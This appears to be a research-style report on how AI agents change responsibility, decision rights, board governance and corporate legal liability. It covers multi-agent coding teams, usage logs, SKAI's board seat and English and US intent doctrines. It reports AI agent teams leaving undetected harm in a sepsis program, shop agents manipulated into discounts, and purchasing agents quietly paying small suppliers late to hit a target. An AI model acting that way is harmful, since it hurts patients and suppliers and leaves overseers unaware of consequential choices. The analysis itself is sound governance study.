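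The programmers in a team each wrote one part of the program and tended to stay within it. They were less likely than a single agent to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing sick patients, and to fix the problem once they had seen it. Across models, single agents outperformed teams by 24 points, but the gap shrank to four points when Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. This suggests that most of the gap comes from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others.

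The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the agents' behaviour from the transcripts, but it had already been given the number of sepsis cases each program had missed. Although it had to quote the transcript for every behaviour it recorded, the information that patients went untreated may have biased it towards finding signs of neglect.

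The researchers also tried to repair the teams. These are the average gains over an ordinary team in the share of sepsis cases caught.

| Change to the team | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 (not statistically significant) |
| Written safety specification | 15 |
| Named safety lead | 26 |
| Safety lead and written specification | 32 |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, and was responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, and neither did having reviewers approve each part. The lead alone gave uneven results on two of the five models, while the lead and the specification together worked on all five. The specification seems to have worked differently from the lead, making the agents more cautious without making them test more.

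Results were less clear when the agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation. The lead and the specification together usually helped, but testing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the models were Claude models, and the teams included no people.

At the manufacturer, a purchasing agent with authority over every payment date might have noticed that the firm was breaking its promises to small suppliers. But the sepsis teams had an explicit safety goal, whereas the board's order did not mention small suppliers. Someone would have to tell the lead to protect them, and the lead's interventions would then at least partly express that person's intention. Wiles similarly recommends that a particular person own each AI agent and answer for its mistakes. Her experiment did not test that arrangement, and Srinivasan and colleagues tested only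 AI leads.

### From a review task to months of work

Random assignment is good for isolating how a label affects attention, or how a team's structure affects what the agents check, but it is much less useful for finding out who directs a firm. Wiles and colleagues chose the documents and decided what counted as an error, so the managers in their study had nothing to direct. The managers couldn't rewrite ALEX-3's instructions or learn from the mistakes in last month's budget. A 20-minute task also can't show how a manager's checking might change over a year, whether by increasing after an embarrassing error or decreasing after a long run of good work.

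*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes recording in real time what people delegate, what they inspect and when they take control back. It points out that someone who delegates a lot but steps in promptly may oversee an AI better than someone who delegates little and inspects nothing. At the manufacturer, researchers could log every change to the agents' instructions and then check whether payment dates moved. They could also name a human owner for the agents in randomly chosen product categories and compare those categories with the rest.

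Such a study could rank managers quite differently from an error-spotting test. One manager might find nine of ten late payments every month and correct each by hand, while another finds only three but then changes the agents' instructions. The first would score three times as high on the test, though only the second would have changed what the office does.

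## How AI adoption moves decision rights inside organizations

A manager needs the right to change the purchasing agents' instructions. Such a decision right is a recognized power to settle a given kind of question for an organization, such as when to pay a supplier or whom to hire. One prediction is that when a firm adopts AI, front-line workers gain expert knowledge, so they settle more questions themselves and the hierarchy gets flatter. A rival prediction is that AI lets the people at the top see more of what happens below them and decide more of it. Where decision rights go affects whose intentions a firm's actions are likely to express, since people usually intend what they have knowingly decided.

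### Routine problems below, exceptions above

The economist Luis Garicano's theory of knowledge hierarchies (2000) can support either prediction. In this theory, firms use hierarchies to save on the cost of knowledge. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) sets out a simple version. Workers face some common problems and some rare ones. Teaching every worker to solve all of them would be expensive, so workers learn to solve the common ones and pass the rest up to a manager who specializes in them. In a law firm, for example, junior lawyers prepare documents and partners add the expert knowledge. The firm saves on training but has to pay for the time the manager spends answering questions.

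The level at which people make decisions therefore depends on how easily workers can acquire knowledge and how easily they can ask a manager. If knowledge becomes easier to acquire, workers learn to solve more problems and ask less often. If asking becomes easier, the firm can train workers less and let the manager decide more. Bloom and colleagues illustrate this with ambassadors and nurses. A century ago, an ambassador to a distant country could decide on war and peace because it was so hard to consult the government at home. Ambassadors now make few major decisions, while nurses can diagnose many complaints that used to require a doctor.

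Suppose, for illustration, that each of the manufacturer's human buyers faces 100 questions a week and initially refers 20 to the head of purchasing, who has 40 hours a week to answer them. Each question takes the head six minutes, so each buyer's questions take two hours and the head can support 20 buyers. Better information might let each buyer refer only ten questions. Better communication might instead halve the time each question takes, and the firm might respond by training buyers less, so that each refers 40.

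| | Buyers decide | The head decides | Buyers per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80% | 20% | 20 |
| Cheaper information | 90% | 10% | 40 |
| Cheaper communication | 60% | 40% | 20 |

Economists call the number of buyers per head the span of control. In this example, the span stays at 20 when communication becomes easier, even though the head decides twice as many questions. Decisions can therefore move up a firm's hierarchy without changing its organization chart.

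### Models of AI in a hierarchy

AI can lower both costs. A buyer can ask a chatbot whether a contract allows early payment instead of asking the head, and headquarters can have software summarize every buyer's correspondence each morning. The theory doesn't determine which effect is larger. It also doesn't obviously account for an AI agent that settles a question itself. If agents take over the 80% of questions that the buyers used to settle, those decisions move neither up nor down the human hierarchy.

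In *Strategic Automation and Decision-Making Authority*, Dogan, Jacquillat and Yildirim predict that a firm becomes more likely to make decisions at the top as its capacity for automation grows. Middle managers then concentrate on day-to-day operations and have less say in strategy. The firm in their model can automate production tasks in each of its two divisions. Its principal and two divisional managers communicate by "cheap talk", messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff and that the receiver can't verify. Centralized firms may automate the divisions that face more risk and uncertainty, while decentralized firms may automate those that face less.

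The head of purchasing is a middle manager of this kind. In the model, middle managers keep the day-to-day operations, but the AI agents now run those at the manufacturer. If the board also took over purchasing strategy, the head would have very little left to decide.

*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) presents another model that builds on Garicano's. In this model, generative AI sometimes produces wrong answers that look right, so someone who knows the subject has to check its work. A firm can use the AI among its workers or among its experts, either to do tasks alone or to help people do them. The firm's choice changes how much its junior staff need to know.

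| Where the firm uses AI | AI does the task | AI helps a person do it |
|---|---|---|
| Among workers | Fewer workers, who need to know more | Workers can know less |
| Among experts | Workers can know less | Workers can know less |

In all four cases, the number of workers per expert first falls and then rises as the AI improves. When AI does the workers' tasks, the firm at first needs fewer workers but about as many experts. Later, it also needs fewer experts, because the more knowledgeable workers it has hired pass fewer problems up to them. In the other three cases, the firm at first hires people who know less and so ask for help more often. Only a much better AI saves the experts enough time to make up for this. Xu and colleagues warn that firms which cut senior staff too early may run short of people to check the AI's work and handle exceptions.

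This usefully corrects the idea that AI simply flattens firms, but the model is about who knows enough to catch a wrong answer. In the case of the late payments, the agents calculated the saving correctly under the firm's accounting rule, so an expert who checked their sums would have found nothing to correct. The firm lacked somebody with the right to decide that small suppliers should pay for the saving, and a larger staff of checkers would not necessarily have included that person.

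### Factories where researchers measured the right to decide

In a 2014 study in *Management Science*, Bloom and colleagues tested the theory on manufacturing plants in the United States and Europe. Unlike much of the later research on AI, their study measured decision rights directly. They surveyed plants about how much the plant manager, rather than headquarters, decided on investment, hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. They also asked whether production workers or their managers set the workers' tasks and pace.

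The results fit the theory. Plant managers had more autonomy where the firm had enterprise resource planning software, which brings data on orders, stocks, deliveries and finance into one system. Production workers had more autonomy where they had software for computer-assisted design and manufacturing. Both groups had less autonomy where the firm had an intranet, which makes communication easier.

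A firm that already trusts its plant managers might also be more willing to buy them software, which would produce the same pattern. To deal with this, Bloom and colleagues used a plant's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the first major vendor of such software started. Plants closer to Walldorf were more likely to have the software, for reasons that probably had little to do with how much headquarters trusted their managers. For intranets, they used differences in telecommunications costs caused by national regulation. Both methods strengthened the results.

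Evidence on predictive analytics, a technology closer to AI, suggests the opposite. This software uses past data to forecast such things as demand. Labro, Lang and Omartian, in *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture*, used US Census data on more than 25,000 manufacturing plants to compare 2010 with 2015, when the software had become much more common. Headquarters decided which data the plants should gather, and this was associated with less delegation of decisions. More people in these plants also knew about the firm's numerical targets.

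The two findings are compatible if decision rights move to the people whose knowledge a technology improves. Planning software gave plant managers information they would otherwise have had to get from headquarters. Forecasts made from data that headquarters chose may have given headquarters knowledge that only the plant manager used to have. But Labro and colleagues report only an association, and firms that were already centralizing may have bought analytics to help them do it.

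The factory studies are a baseline for an office of AI agents, not a forecast, because they covered how decisions were divided among people, and a person was responsible for each one. Labro and colleagues' finding about targets may be the most relevant to the manufacturer, since its agents also had a numerical target and little guidance about anything else.

### Use, layers and rights

Research on generative AI tends to conflate how much people at each level use it, how many layers of management a firm has, and who has the right to decide. These can change separately. A trainee might draft every supply contract with a chatbot and still need a manager's signature on each one. A firm could also remove a layer of managers and transfer their decision rights to the board.

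Usage is the easiest of the three to measure, because AI companies have the logs. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,764 organizations six months after each adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organizations. The researchers matched more than 17 million messages to job titles. In the average firm, managers and directors made up about 24% of weekly users, executives about 10%, and early-career workers and trainees about 7%. The early-career users were the most active, sending eight or nine more messages a week than the average user in their firm, while managers and executives sent fewer. All the researchers work for OpenAI or were paid contractors for it.

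These figures count messages, so they don't show that AI empowers junior staff. A trainee who sends 30 messages while formatting a report has decided much less than an executive who sends one about closing a plant. Chatterji and colleagues caution that the number of messages is not a complete measure of economic importance. They also lack job titles for some users and don't know how many people at each level never use the product, so their percentages are not adoption rates.

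A team led by Manuel Hoffmann of Harvard Business School followed 50,032 software developers from 2022 to 2024, half of whom used GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that writes code. According to Harvard Business Review's *How AI Is Redefining Managerial Roles* (2025), access to Copilot raised coding as a share of their activity by 5% and lowered project management by 10%. Copilot users also worked in smaller groups and asked managers and colleagues for help less often. The researchers expect firms to need fewer middle managers as a result.

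The claim about layers is a prediction, since the researchers observed only how developers spent their time. Some decisions probably did move. A developer who no longer asks a manager how to fix a bug now makes that decision, perhaps with Copilot making most of the choice. But somebody else may still decide which bugs matter and when the product is ready to sell. In an interview published with the article, Edwige Sacco of the accounting firm KPMG similarly says that junior associates now arrive at strategy meetings as well prepared as managers used to be. This may give them more influence, but it doesn't give them the right to decide the strategy.

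*Skill Deprioritization*, a study in *Management Science*, used job advertisements to track the skills that 1,820 listed US companies sought in the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It compared firms whose occupations were more exposed to generative AI with those whose occupations were less exposed. In the more exposed firms, demand fell by 21.3% for coordination skills and by 23% for skills in dividing work into tasks. Demand for people to monitor others' work also fell. Demand for skills in assigning people to tasks, setting incentives or resolving conflicts did not change significantly.

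The skills that held up seem closer to decision-making than the ones that declined. Resolving a conflict between treasury and purchasing requires a decision in a way that coordinating their calendars does not. So firms may have expected AI to take over the work that supports decisions while people kept making them. But the study covers only the first year after ChatGPT's release, and it treats its results as early signs of what firms expected, not as evidence that they had reorganized.

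Other studies have measured employment and management layers, which don't directly show who holds decision rights. Xu and colleagues report two studies in which junior employment fell at firms or in occupations with more AI, while senior employment stayed about the same. Chatterji and colleagues cite research by Kim and Koning (2026), who found that startups built around AI are smaller and flatter than comparable firms. But the founder of a flat startup may still decide everything, and a firm that stops hiring juniors becomes more top-heavy without anyone's decision rights changing.

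*From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) makes the same distinction, arguing that giving everyone expert knowledge flattens a hierarchy only if the firm also redistributes the authority to decide. It suggests measuring this by whether front-line workers can act on an AI's recommendation without asking, whether the output goes to them or to their supervisor, and what happens when a person and the AI disagree. The third measure would have exposed a gap at the manufacturer, which had no procedure for disagreements with its agents about payment dates because nobody had expected any.

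Researchers using these measures would also have to allow for reverse causation, because managers help decide whether their organizations adopt AI. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain one of three short videos. Compared with managers who watched a neutral video, those who watched one about AI displacing workers were less willing to adopt AI or argue for it, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two-thirds of them scored below the neutral group's average. A video about AI's benefits for productivity had no significant effect on average.

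Managers with more decision authority were also keener on AI from the start, so a survey might find that managers at firms with more AI have more authority, even if AI gave them none of it. Employees lower in the hierarchy can also block a technology, even without the formal right to do so. Merritt and colleagues describe a study of football factories in Pakistan in which workers misled the owners about a technology that would have cut costs, and few factories adopted it. Those workers had what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, which a survey of formal rights would not have measured.

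### How much users leave to the agent

AI companies' logs can show how people divide decisions with an agent while they work, which surveys of firms can't. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, by some 235,000 people. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and sorted them into planning, such as what to do and what counts as finished, and execution, such as which files to change. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

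People who knew more about the task left more of the work to the agent. An instruction from a novice led to about 5 actions, and one from an expert led to about 12. Experts also reached a verified success more often, which is evidence against treating delegation as a sign that the person has lost control. An expert can say precisely what the agent should do, so a single instruction covers more of the work.

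Experience with the tool had a similar effect. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, though someone who approves every step has less need to interrupt. Anthropic takes these differences to mean that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Selection could explain part of the differences, since people who reach 750 sessions may already have differed from the others when they started.

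Claude Code handed some decisions back to people. On the hardest tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the most common reason it stopped was to offer a choice between approaches. Across other companies' agents built on Anthropic's models, about 73% of actions seemed to have a person involved in some way. Nearly half of all the actions were in software engineering, so this is weak evidence about purchasing.

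Delegation has grown quickly since then. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies Codex, OpenAI's equivalent of Claude Code. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Among people active on Codex or ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts had used Codex in the previous four weeks, compared with 17.3% of those with business accounts and almost everyone at OpenAI. All of these groups had access to the same technology, so Johnston and colleagues think much depends on how an organization arranges its work and reviews the results. They are all OpenAI staff or paid contractors, and OpenAI, like Anthropic, sells the agents it studies and gains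 if delegation looks safe and productive.

Neither company's logs record who had the right to decide. If a junior buyer tells an agent to move all payment dates back by a month, Anthropic's method would attribute the decision to the user, whether or not the firm lets junior buyers do that. The buyer might also be carrying out an order that a director gave in a meeting the day before. The 400,000 sessions also exclude agents that run without a person in the conversation, as the purchasing agents do most of the time.

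The line between planning and execution is also a poor guide to which decisions matter. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for single actions but rejected 39% of plans. Since August, an automated check has replaced approval of each action as the default on individual and team subscriptions. At the manufacturer, choosing a payment date would probably have counted as execution, like choosing a file. If the agents had presented "pay small suppliers 60 days late" as a plan, the head of purchasing might well have rejected it.

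## AI systems on boards and in executive posts

The manufacturer's purchasing agents had wide powers but no title. A few organizations have done the reverse and given an AI system a senior title, such as director, chief executive or even government minister. The title may come with a vote, but that doesn't necessarily change what the organization does. An AI system without a title or a vote can still influence the people who decide.

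### SKAI's seat in Kazakhstan

The best-documented appointment is at Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, which holds state assets in railways, oil, mining and other industries. The government is its only shareholder and chooses the directors. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, an AI system called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) joined the board on 26 September 2025. The fund unveiled it in October, when Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) called it a digital independent member of the board with voting rights. Its vote covers strategic, financial and governance decisions, as Marabai (2025) reports in *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*

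SKAI attended its first meeting later that month. *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025) reports that SKAI presented figures on the fund's purchases from domestic producers. Purchases for the first nine months had grown by 75% in a year, from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge. The growth rate matches these totals, but the report also lists 414 contracts with 516 producers for the earlier year, which is possible only if some contracts covered several producers.

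According to *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026), the fund's chief executive said that SKAI "voted on all the items" at this meeting. The official account doesn't give the votes for and against, so it doesn't show whether SKAI disagreed with anyone. It does describe a report on procurement, which a member of staff could have presented.

SKAI's title is legally doubtful. Kazakhstan's main company law, *On joint stock companies*, allows only individuals to be directors. The fund has replied that a separate law lets its sole shareholder, the government, elect the board. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, objects that this rule settles who elects the directors but not who is eligible. If the fund were right, the government might be able to elect a company as a director, which the main company law doesn't allow. Birchall reports that the country's financial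 regulator considers the appointment a breach of national law.

SKAI has stayed on the board, but with a lesser title. The fund originally told the stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director. Its later list of board members names four independent directors, all human, and identifies SKAI only as a member. In 2026, the chapter *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder* in a draft listing document for the fund's railway company described SKAI as "an additional member on a pilot basis".

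### When one vote can change a decision

In Kazakhstan, each director has one vote, and boards normally decide by a simple majority of those attending. A company's charter may let the chair break a tie. Samruk-Kazyna had six human directors when SKAI joined and seven after an appointment in April 2026. The table is for meetings where everyone attends and votes.

| Board | How the people split | What SKAI's vote can do |
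|---|---|---|
| Six people and SKAI | 3–3 | Decide the question |
| Six people and SKAI | 4–2 or wider | Nothing |
| Seven people and SKAI | 4–3 | Turn the result into a tie |
| Seven people and SKAI | 5–2 or wider | Nothing |

Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov chairs the board. If he can break ties, SKAI's vote could help a minority of three win on the larger board, but only if he is one of them. On the smaller board, its vote could have decided a 3–3 split against him.

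Even splits are probably rare. If each of six people had a 95% chance of supporting any proposal, independently of the others, they would split 3–3 about once in 470 votes. The board considered 79 matters in 2025, so at that rate SKAI would cast the deciding vote about once every six years. Real directors influence one another and tend to disagree about the same few proposals, so this estimate only illustrates how seldom a single vote matters on a board that usually agrees.

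The fund also has a legal reason to avoid relying on SKAI's vote. If a court disregarded that vote, a proposal would keep its majority only if most of the human directors had supported it. Ospanov raises two procedural questions that don't depend on the vote count, which are who would sign SKAI's ballot when the board votes in writing and whether SKAI would count towards the quorum. A director who voted against a decision, or a shareholder whose interests it harms, can challenge it in court for a breach of procedure. Although the fund's only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI, Ospanov advises investors to get a written promise of compensation in case a court annuls a decision that SKAI took part in.

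### Who controls the vote

Vyacheslav Polovinko, a media analyst, told the Central Asian news outlet Fergana News that people would write SKAI's prompts and that outsiders would never learn how. Ospanov points out that people also have to load the board papers and set up SKAI's part in each meeting. The law forbids directors from transferring their functions to others, and a court might treat this help as a transfer. Samruk-Kazyna develops the wider SKAI system in-house, and SKAI runs on a computer owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's portfolio companies.

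The board is supposed to supervise the fund's managers, but the head of management already has a seat on it. If the managers' staff also write SKAI's instructions, management may in effect have two votes on the board. The fund requires directors to declare conflicts of interest and not to vote on the matters concerned. SKAI seems to have a conflict whenever the board discusses Kazakhtelecom's computing contracts, but a person would probably have to point it out.

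Whose intention SKAI's vote expresses depends on what its instructions leave open. If the staff tell it to support whatever management proposes, the vote expresses management's intention. If they give it the law and the board papers without knowing how it will vote, they have authorized a vote without intending the result, much as the head of purchasing authorized the agents to set payment dates. The fund could test this by giving SKAI the papers for a past decision several times, changing the wording of the instructions or the underlying model. If the vote changed with the wording, the people who write the instructions would have much of the power formally given to SKAI.

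SKAI's vote may also favour decisions like those the board has made before, since the fund gave it the board's documents from 2008 onwards. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev wants the fund to change. On 1 December 2026 he criticized its ineffective boards and excessive bureaucracy, as Kemelova (2026) reports in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*. He also objected that the fund writes its own procurement rules, makes the purchases and checks its own compliance. Many of these complaints are older than SKAI, so they don't show that it failed, but a similar objection applies to SKAI because the fund built it to help supervise the fund.

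### A veto, two titles and an agenda

According to Fergana News, the first AI system with a vote on a board was VITAL, an algorithm that the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures appointed to its board in 2014. Dmitry Kaminskiy, the firm's managing partner, later said that VITAL was only an observer, because Hong Kong law did not recognize it as a director, but that the firm would not make an investment unless VITAL's analysis supported it. If that is accurate, VITAL had more influence than SKAI despite having no legal vote, because it could stop any investment, while one vote in seven rarely decides the outcome. The partners could presumably have dropped this rule at any time.

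In 2022 NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese gaming company, gave the title of rotating chief executive to a virtual executive called Tang Yu. NetDragon also described Tang Yu as a data hub and analytical tool for supporting decisions, which is a much smaller job than running a company. The title would mean more if NetDragon could point to a decision that Tang Yu had made and the company's human managers had opposed. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) concludes that earlier attempts at an AI chief executive fell short.

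In September 2025, Albania's government named an AI system called Diella as a minister to oversee public procurement. Prime Minister Edi Rama promised that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption", but the president's decree made Rama directly responsible for Diella, according to the Tirana Times (2025). The opposition objected to that part of the decree (Albanian Times, *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister*). In formal terms, Diella is closer to software in the prime minister's office than to a colleague who could disagree with him. The actor Anila Bisha is suing the government and says she never agreed to the use of her face and voice for Diella's avatar (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*).

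In April 2026, Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed firms, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. It has not given the agent a title. Birchall, citing *The Times*, reports that directors and executives use the agent to plan agendas and prepare analysis before meetings. The agent has no vote, but the agenda affects which questions the directors discuss. If an agent left supplier payments off the manufacturer's agenda every month, it would affect the gasket maker more than if it voted on those payments and lost.

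### Businesses that AI agents run

Several experiments have had AI agents run a business without a seat on any board. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people at Andon Labs filled the shelves. By Anthropic's account, it lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and customers talked it into discounts, which gave them a good deal of influence over the prices it set.

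In a second phase, with newer models, the shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic and Andon Labs also gave Claudius a boss, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, to keep it focused on profit. Anthropic reported that Seymour Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on Claude models, which may be why the boss was nearly as generous as its subordinate. An executive title can therefore mean little even when both boss and subordinate are AI systems. These results come from 2025 models, and current ones would probably run a shop better.

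Skyfall AI, a startup, has gone further with "Steve", which it markets as the world's first AI chief executive. In July 2026 it planned to buy a small online business and give Steve control of pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. PYMNTS reports that people would keep only legal and regulatory duties, such as signing documents and filing taxes. But when Skyfall AI announced in November that Steve was running three businesses, it said that a human owner "still sets the direction" and makes the decisions critical to the business.

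The owner controls Steve through a set of rules. Before Steve acts, software checks the type of decision, the spending and the effect on customers. It then allows the action, allows it and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it. An owner could, for instance, allow refunds of up to $30 and require approval for larger ones. Steve can also rewrite its own code and instructions, but only within the owner's limits.

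This system could give the owner real direction if the rules cover the choices that matter. A manufacturer that required approval for large payments would not have caught its agents' late payments, because each was small and cost nothing extra. Skyfall's checks also include rules the system has learned over time, and the company doesn't explain how an owner would find out that one of these was wrong.

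Skyfall says that monthly revenue at one business has grown 2.3-fold over the last quarter, and that a second has stopped shrinking after five years of decline. It doesn't name the businesses. Steve had run the first two for just over two months, so the quarter may include some weeks before it took over, and there is no comparison with what a human manager would have achieved. Skyfall made Steve and also owns the businesses and sets their direction, so it is easier to say whose aims Steve serves than it would be if a customer had bought the software.

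### Why directors have to use their own judgment

Other jurisdictions besides Kazakhstan also require human directors. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person (a human being). Britain lets a company serve as a director of another company, but at least one director must be a natural person. Joanne McEnteggart, whose firm administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, gives Birchall the main reason: a bot cannot be "held personally responsible in law". A human director has a reason to be careful because a court can order her to pay damages or ban her from running companies, whereas software has no money of its own to lose.

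Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgment, but they may still take advice. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. A director can therefore use an AI system's analysis, but she shouldn't vote as it recommends without judging the matter herself.

This duty matters more than SKAI's vote, as a simple calculation shows. On a board of seven where each director who judges for herself is equally likely to vote either way, the result would match the vote of an AI system with one of the seven seats about 66% of the time. If the system had no seat but three directors always followed its advice, the result would match that advice about 94% of the time, because only the other four voting together could defeat it. Real directors don't vote at random, but the comparison suggests that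 a board could pass much of its power to an adviser without appointing it to anything. Mark Freebairn, who recruits directors for the search firm Odgers, warns in Birchall's article that reliance on AI could become a new source of groupthink.

The law gives boards much more freedom to delegate work to people lower in the company. The leading English case followed the 1995 collapse of Barings, a merchant bank brought down by a trader's hidden losses. The court disqualified three former Barings directors. It accepted that directors may delegate tasks and trust the people who do them, but held that they must keep supervising those people and know enough about the business to do so. By that standard, the manufacturer's directors could leave payment dates to the purchasing agents but would have to keep asking how the agents were meeting the target. The standard does not settle how a court would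 decide what the company itself intended.

Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson, two American law professors, argued in *Boards-R-Us* (2014) that shareholders should be able to hire a company to serve as the board, much as they use an audit firm. They wanted to improve boards, not to bring AI into them. But such a company could use AI for most of the analysis and still have assets for a court to seize, which would answer the objection about liability. The arrangement wouldn't show that anyone had exercised judgment, unless the company had to name the people who did.

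Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued that existing law may already let software control a company. A person could set up a limited liability company, bind it by agreement to follow a program's decisions, and then leave it without any human members. Critics doubt that the courts would allow this. If the courts did, the founder's intentions might remain in the agreement, but nobody would have the right to revise them when circumstances changed.

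A more cautious option is to let AI advise the board without voting. International Holding Company, an investment group in Abu Dhabi, has an AI observer called Aiden Insight that follows board discussions and offers analysis. Pippa Begg, who runs the software company Board Intelligence, expects AI to interrupt meetings one day to disagree with directors, but calls giving it a formal vote "a dangerous leap". Such an observer could give directors more reasons to consider, but they would still have to check how often they accepted its analysis without questioning it.

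In a 2026 survey of more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs by Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards, 49% of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions people should continue to make. These reviews may not lead to any change. Much also depends on how boards describe the decisions they reserve for people. If the manufacturer's board had kept "strategy" for people and left "payment administration" to the agents, the gasket maker would still have waited 60 days for her money.

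## How the law finds a firm's intent and knowledge when AI agents act

The manufacturer owes the gasket maker her money whatever anyone there intended, because a claim for an unpaid bill doesn't depend on a state of mind. Many serious wrongs do depend on one, such as fraud, which requires dishonesty, and insider dealing, which requires knowledge of inside information. A court can't question a company itself about what it was thinking, so judges and legislators have made rules about whose thoughts count as the company's. Most of these rules assume that people do all of a company's work. If an AI agent made the choice and no person knew about it, a court that follows these rules may be unable to find that the company had the required state of mind.

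Suppose a new statute creates two offences. The first is letting a payment to a small supplier run late while knowing that it is overdue. The second, which carries a heavier fine, is doing so in order to profit from the delay. Prosecutors charge the manufacturer with both.

### Whose mind counts in England

The traditional English rule, the identification doctrine, treats the thoughts of a company's "directing mind and will" as the company's own. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the reduced packs and charged a customer the full price. The shop's manager should have noticed. Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper care and the fault lay with "another person". The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that the manager counted as another person because he carried out the directors' policies and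 was not part of the company's directing mind. In practice the doctrine covered only board members, according to Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), and critics thought it made large organizations too hard to convict.

No director of the manufacturer knew about the late payments, so under this doctrine the firm is not guilty of either offence. Even if the head of purchasing had been told, the firm might still not be guilty, because the head also carries out the board's policy.

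The Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, loosened the doctrine in *Meridian Global Funds v Securities Commission* (1995). An investment manager at Meridian had used funds that Meridian controlled to buy a large stake in a New Zealand company. New Zealand law required Meridian to disclose the stake as soon as it knew about the purchase, but its board did not know. Lord Hoffmann held that the manager's knowledge was Meridian's. He reasoned that a court should ask whose knowledge counts under the particular statute. If only the directors' knowledge counted, a company could avoid disclosure by keeping them ignorant.

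The late-payment statute is presumably aimed at whoever decides when suppliers get paid. At the manufacturer, AI agents make that decision, and nothing in *Meridian* treats a program's records as knowledge. A court could turn to the head of purchasing instead, but the head knew nothing in the first months.

Parliament has since added a broader rule. Under section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act, in force since 29 June 2026, a company is guilty of any criminal offence that a senior manager commits within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A similar rule had covered only economic crimes, such as bribery and fraud, since December 2023. Prosecutors can still use the identification doctrine instead, as a briefing on Mondaq points out. Under section 250, the company can't defend itself by showing that it took reasonable precautions, and it can be guilty even if it was the victim.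 As of May 2026, according to Slaughter and May, prosecutors had not brought any cases under the earlier rule, so nobody knows how junior a "senior manager" can be.

A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in making decisions about, or actually managing, a substantial part of the organization's activities. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) stresses that this depends on real influence over decisions, not job titles. The test resembles Aghion and Tirole's idea of real authority. It works well when real authority has moved from a director to a regional manager, but badly when it has moved to software. The AI purchasing agents have more influence over payment dates than anyone at the firm, but they are not people and cannot commit an offence. The head of purchasing is probably a senior manager, but was unaware of the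 delay and so did not commit the offence.

### Adding up what employees know

American federal law holds companies responsible for the acts of much more junior employees. Under a doctrine called respondeat superior ("let the master answer"), what employees do and think at work counts as what the company does and thinks. The US Supreme Court applied it to a corporate crime in 1909. Diamantis (2021) explains in *Algorithms Acting Badly* that the doctrine covers even employees who disobey orders, as long as they act within their jobs and intend at least partly to benefit the company. English law's new senior-manager rule does not require an intent to benefit the company.

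If an accounts clerk has noticed that the invoices are overdue, the clerk's knowledge could therefore count as the manufacturer's. But the clerk didn't delay the payments to make money for the firm, so the mental element of the more serious offence is still missing.

Under the collective knowledge doctrine, a firm knows what its employees know between them, even if no single employee knows all of it. In *United States v Bank of New England* (1987), the bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The appeal court held that if three employees each know a different part of a reporting requirement, the bank knows all three parts. At the manufacturer, one employee might know when the firm had promised to pay and another when the money left the bank. The firm would then know that it was paying late, even if the two had never met.

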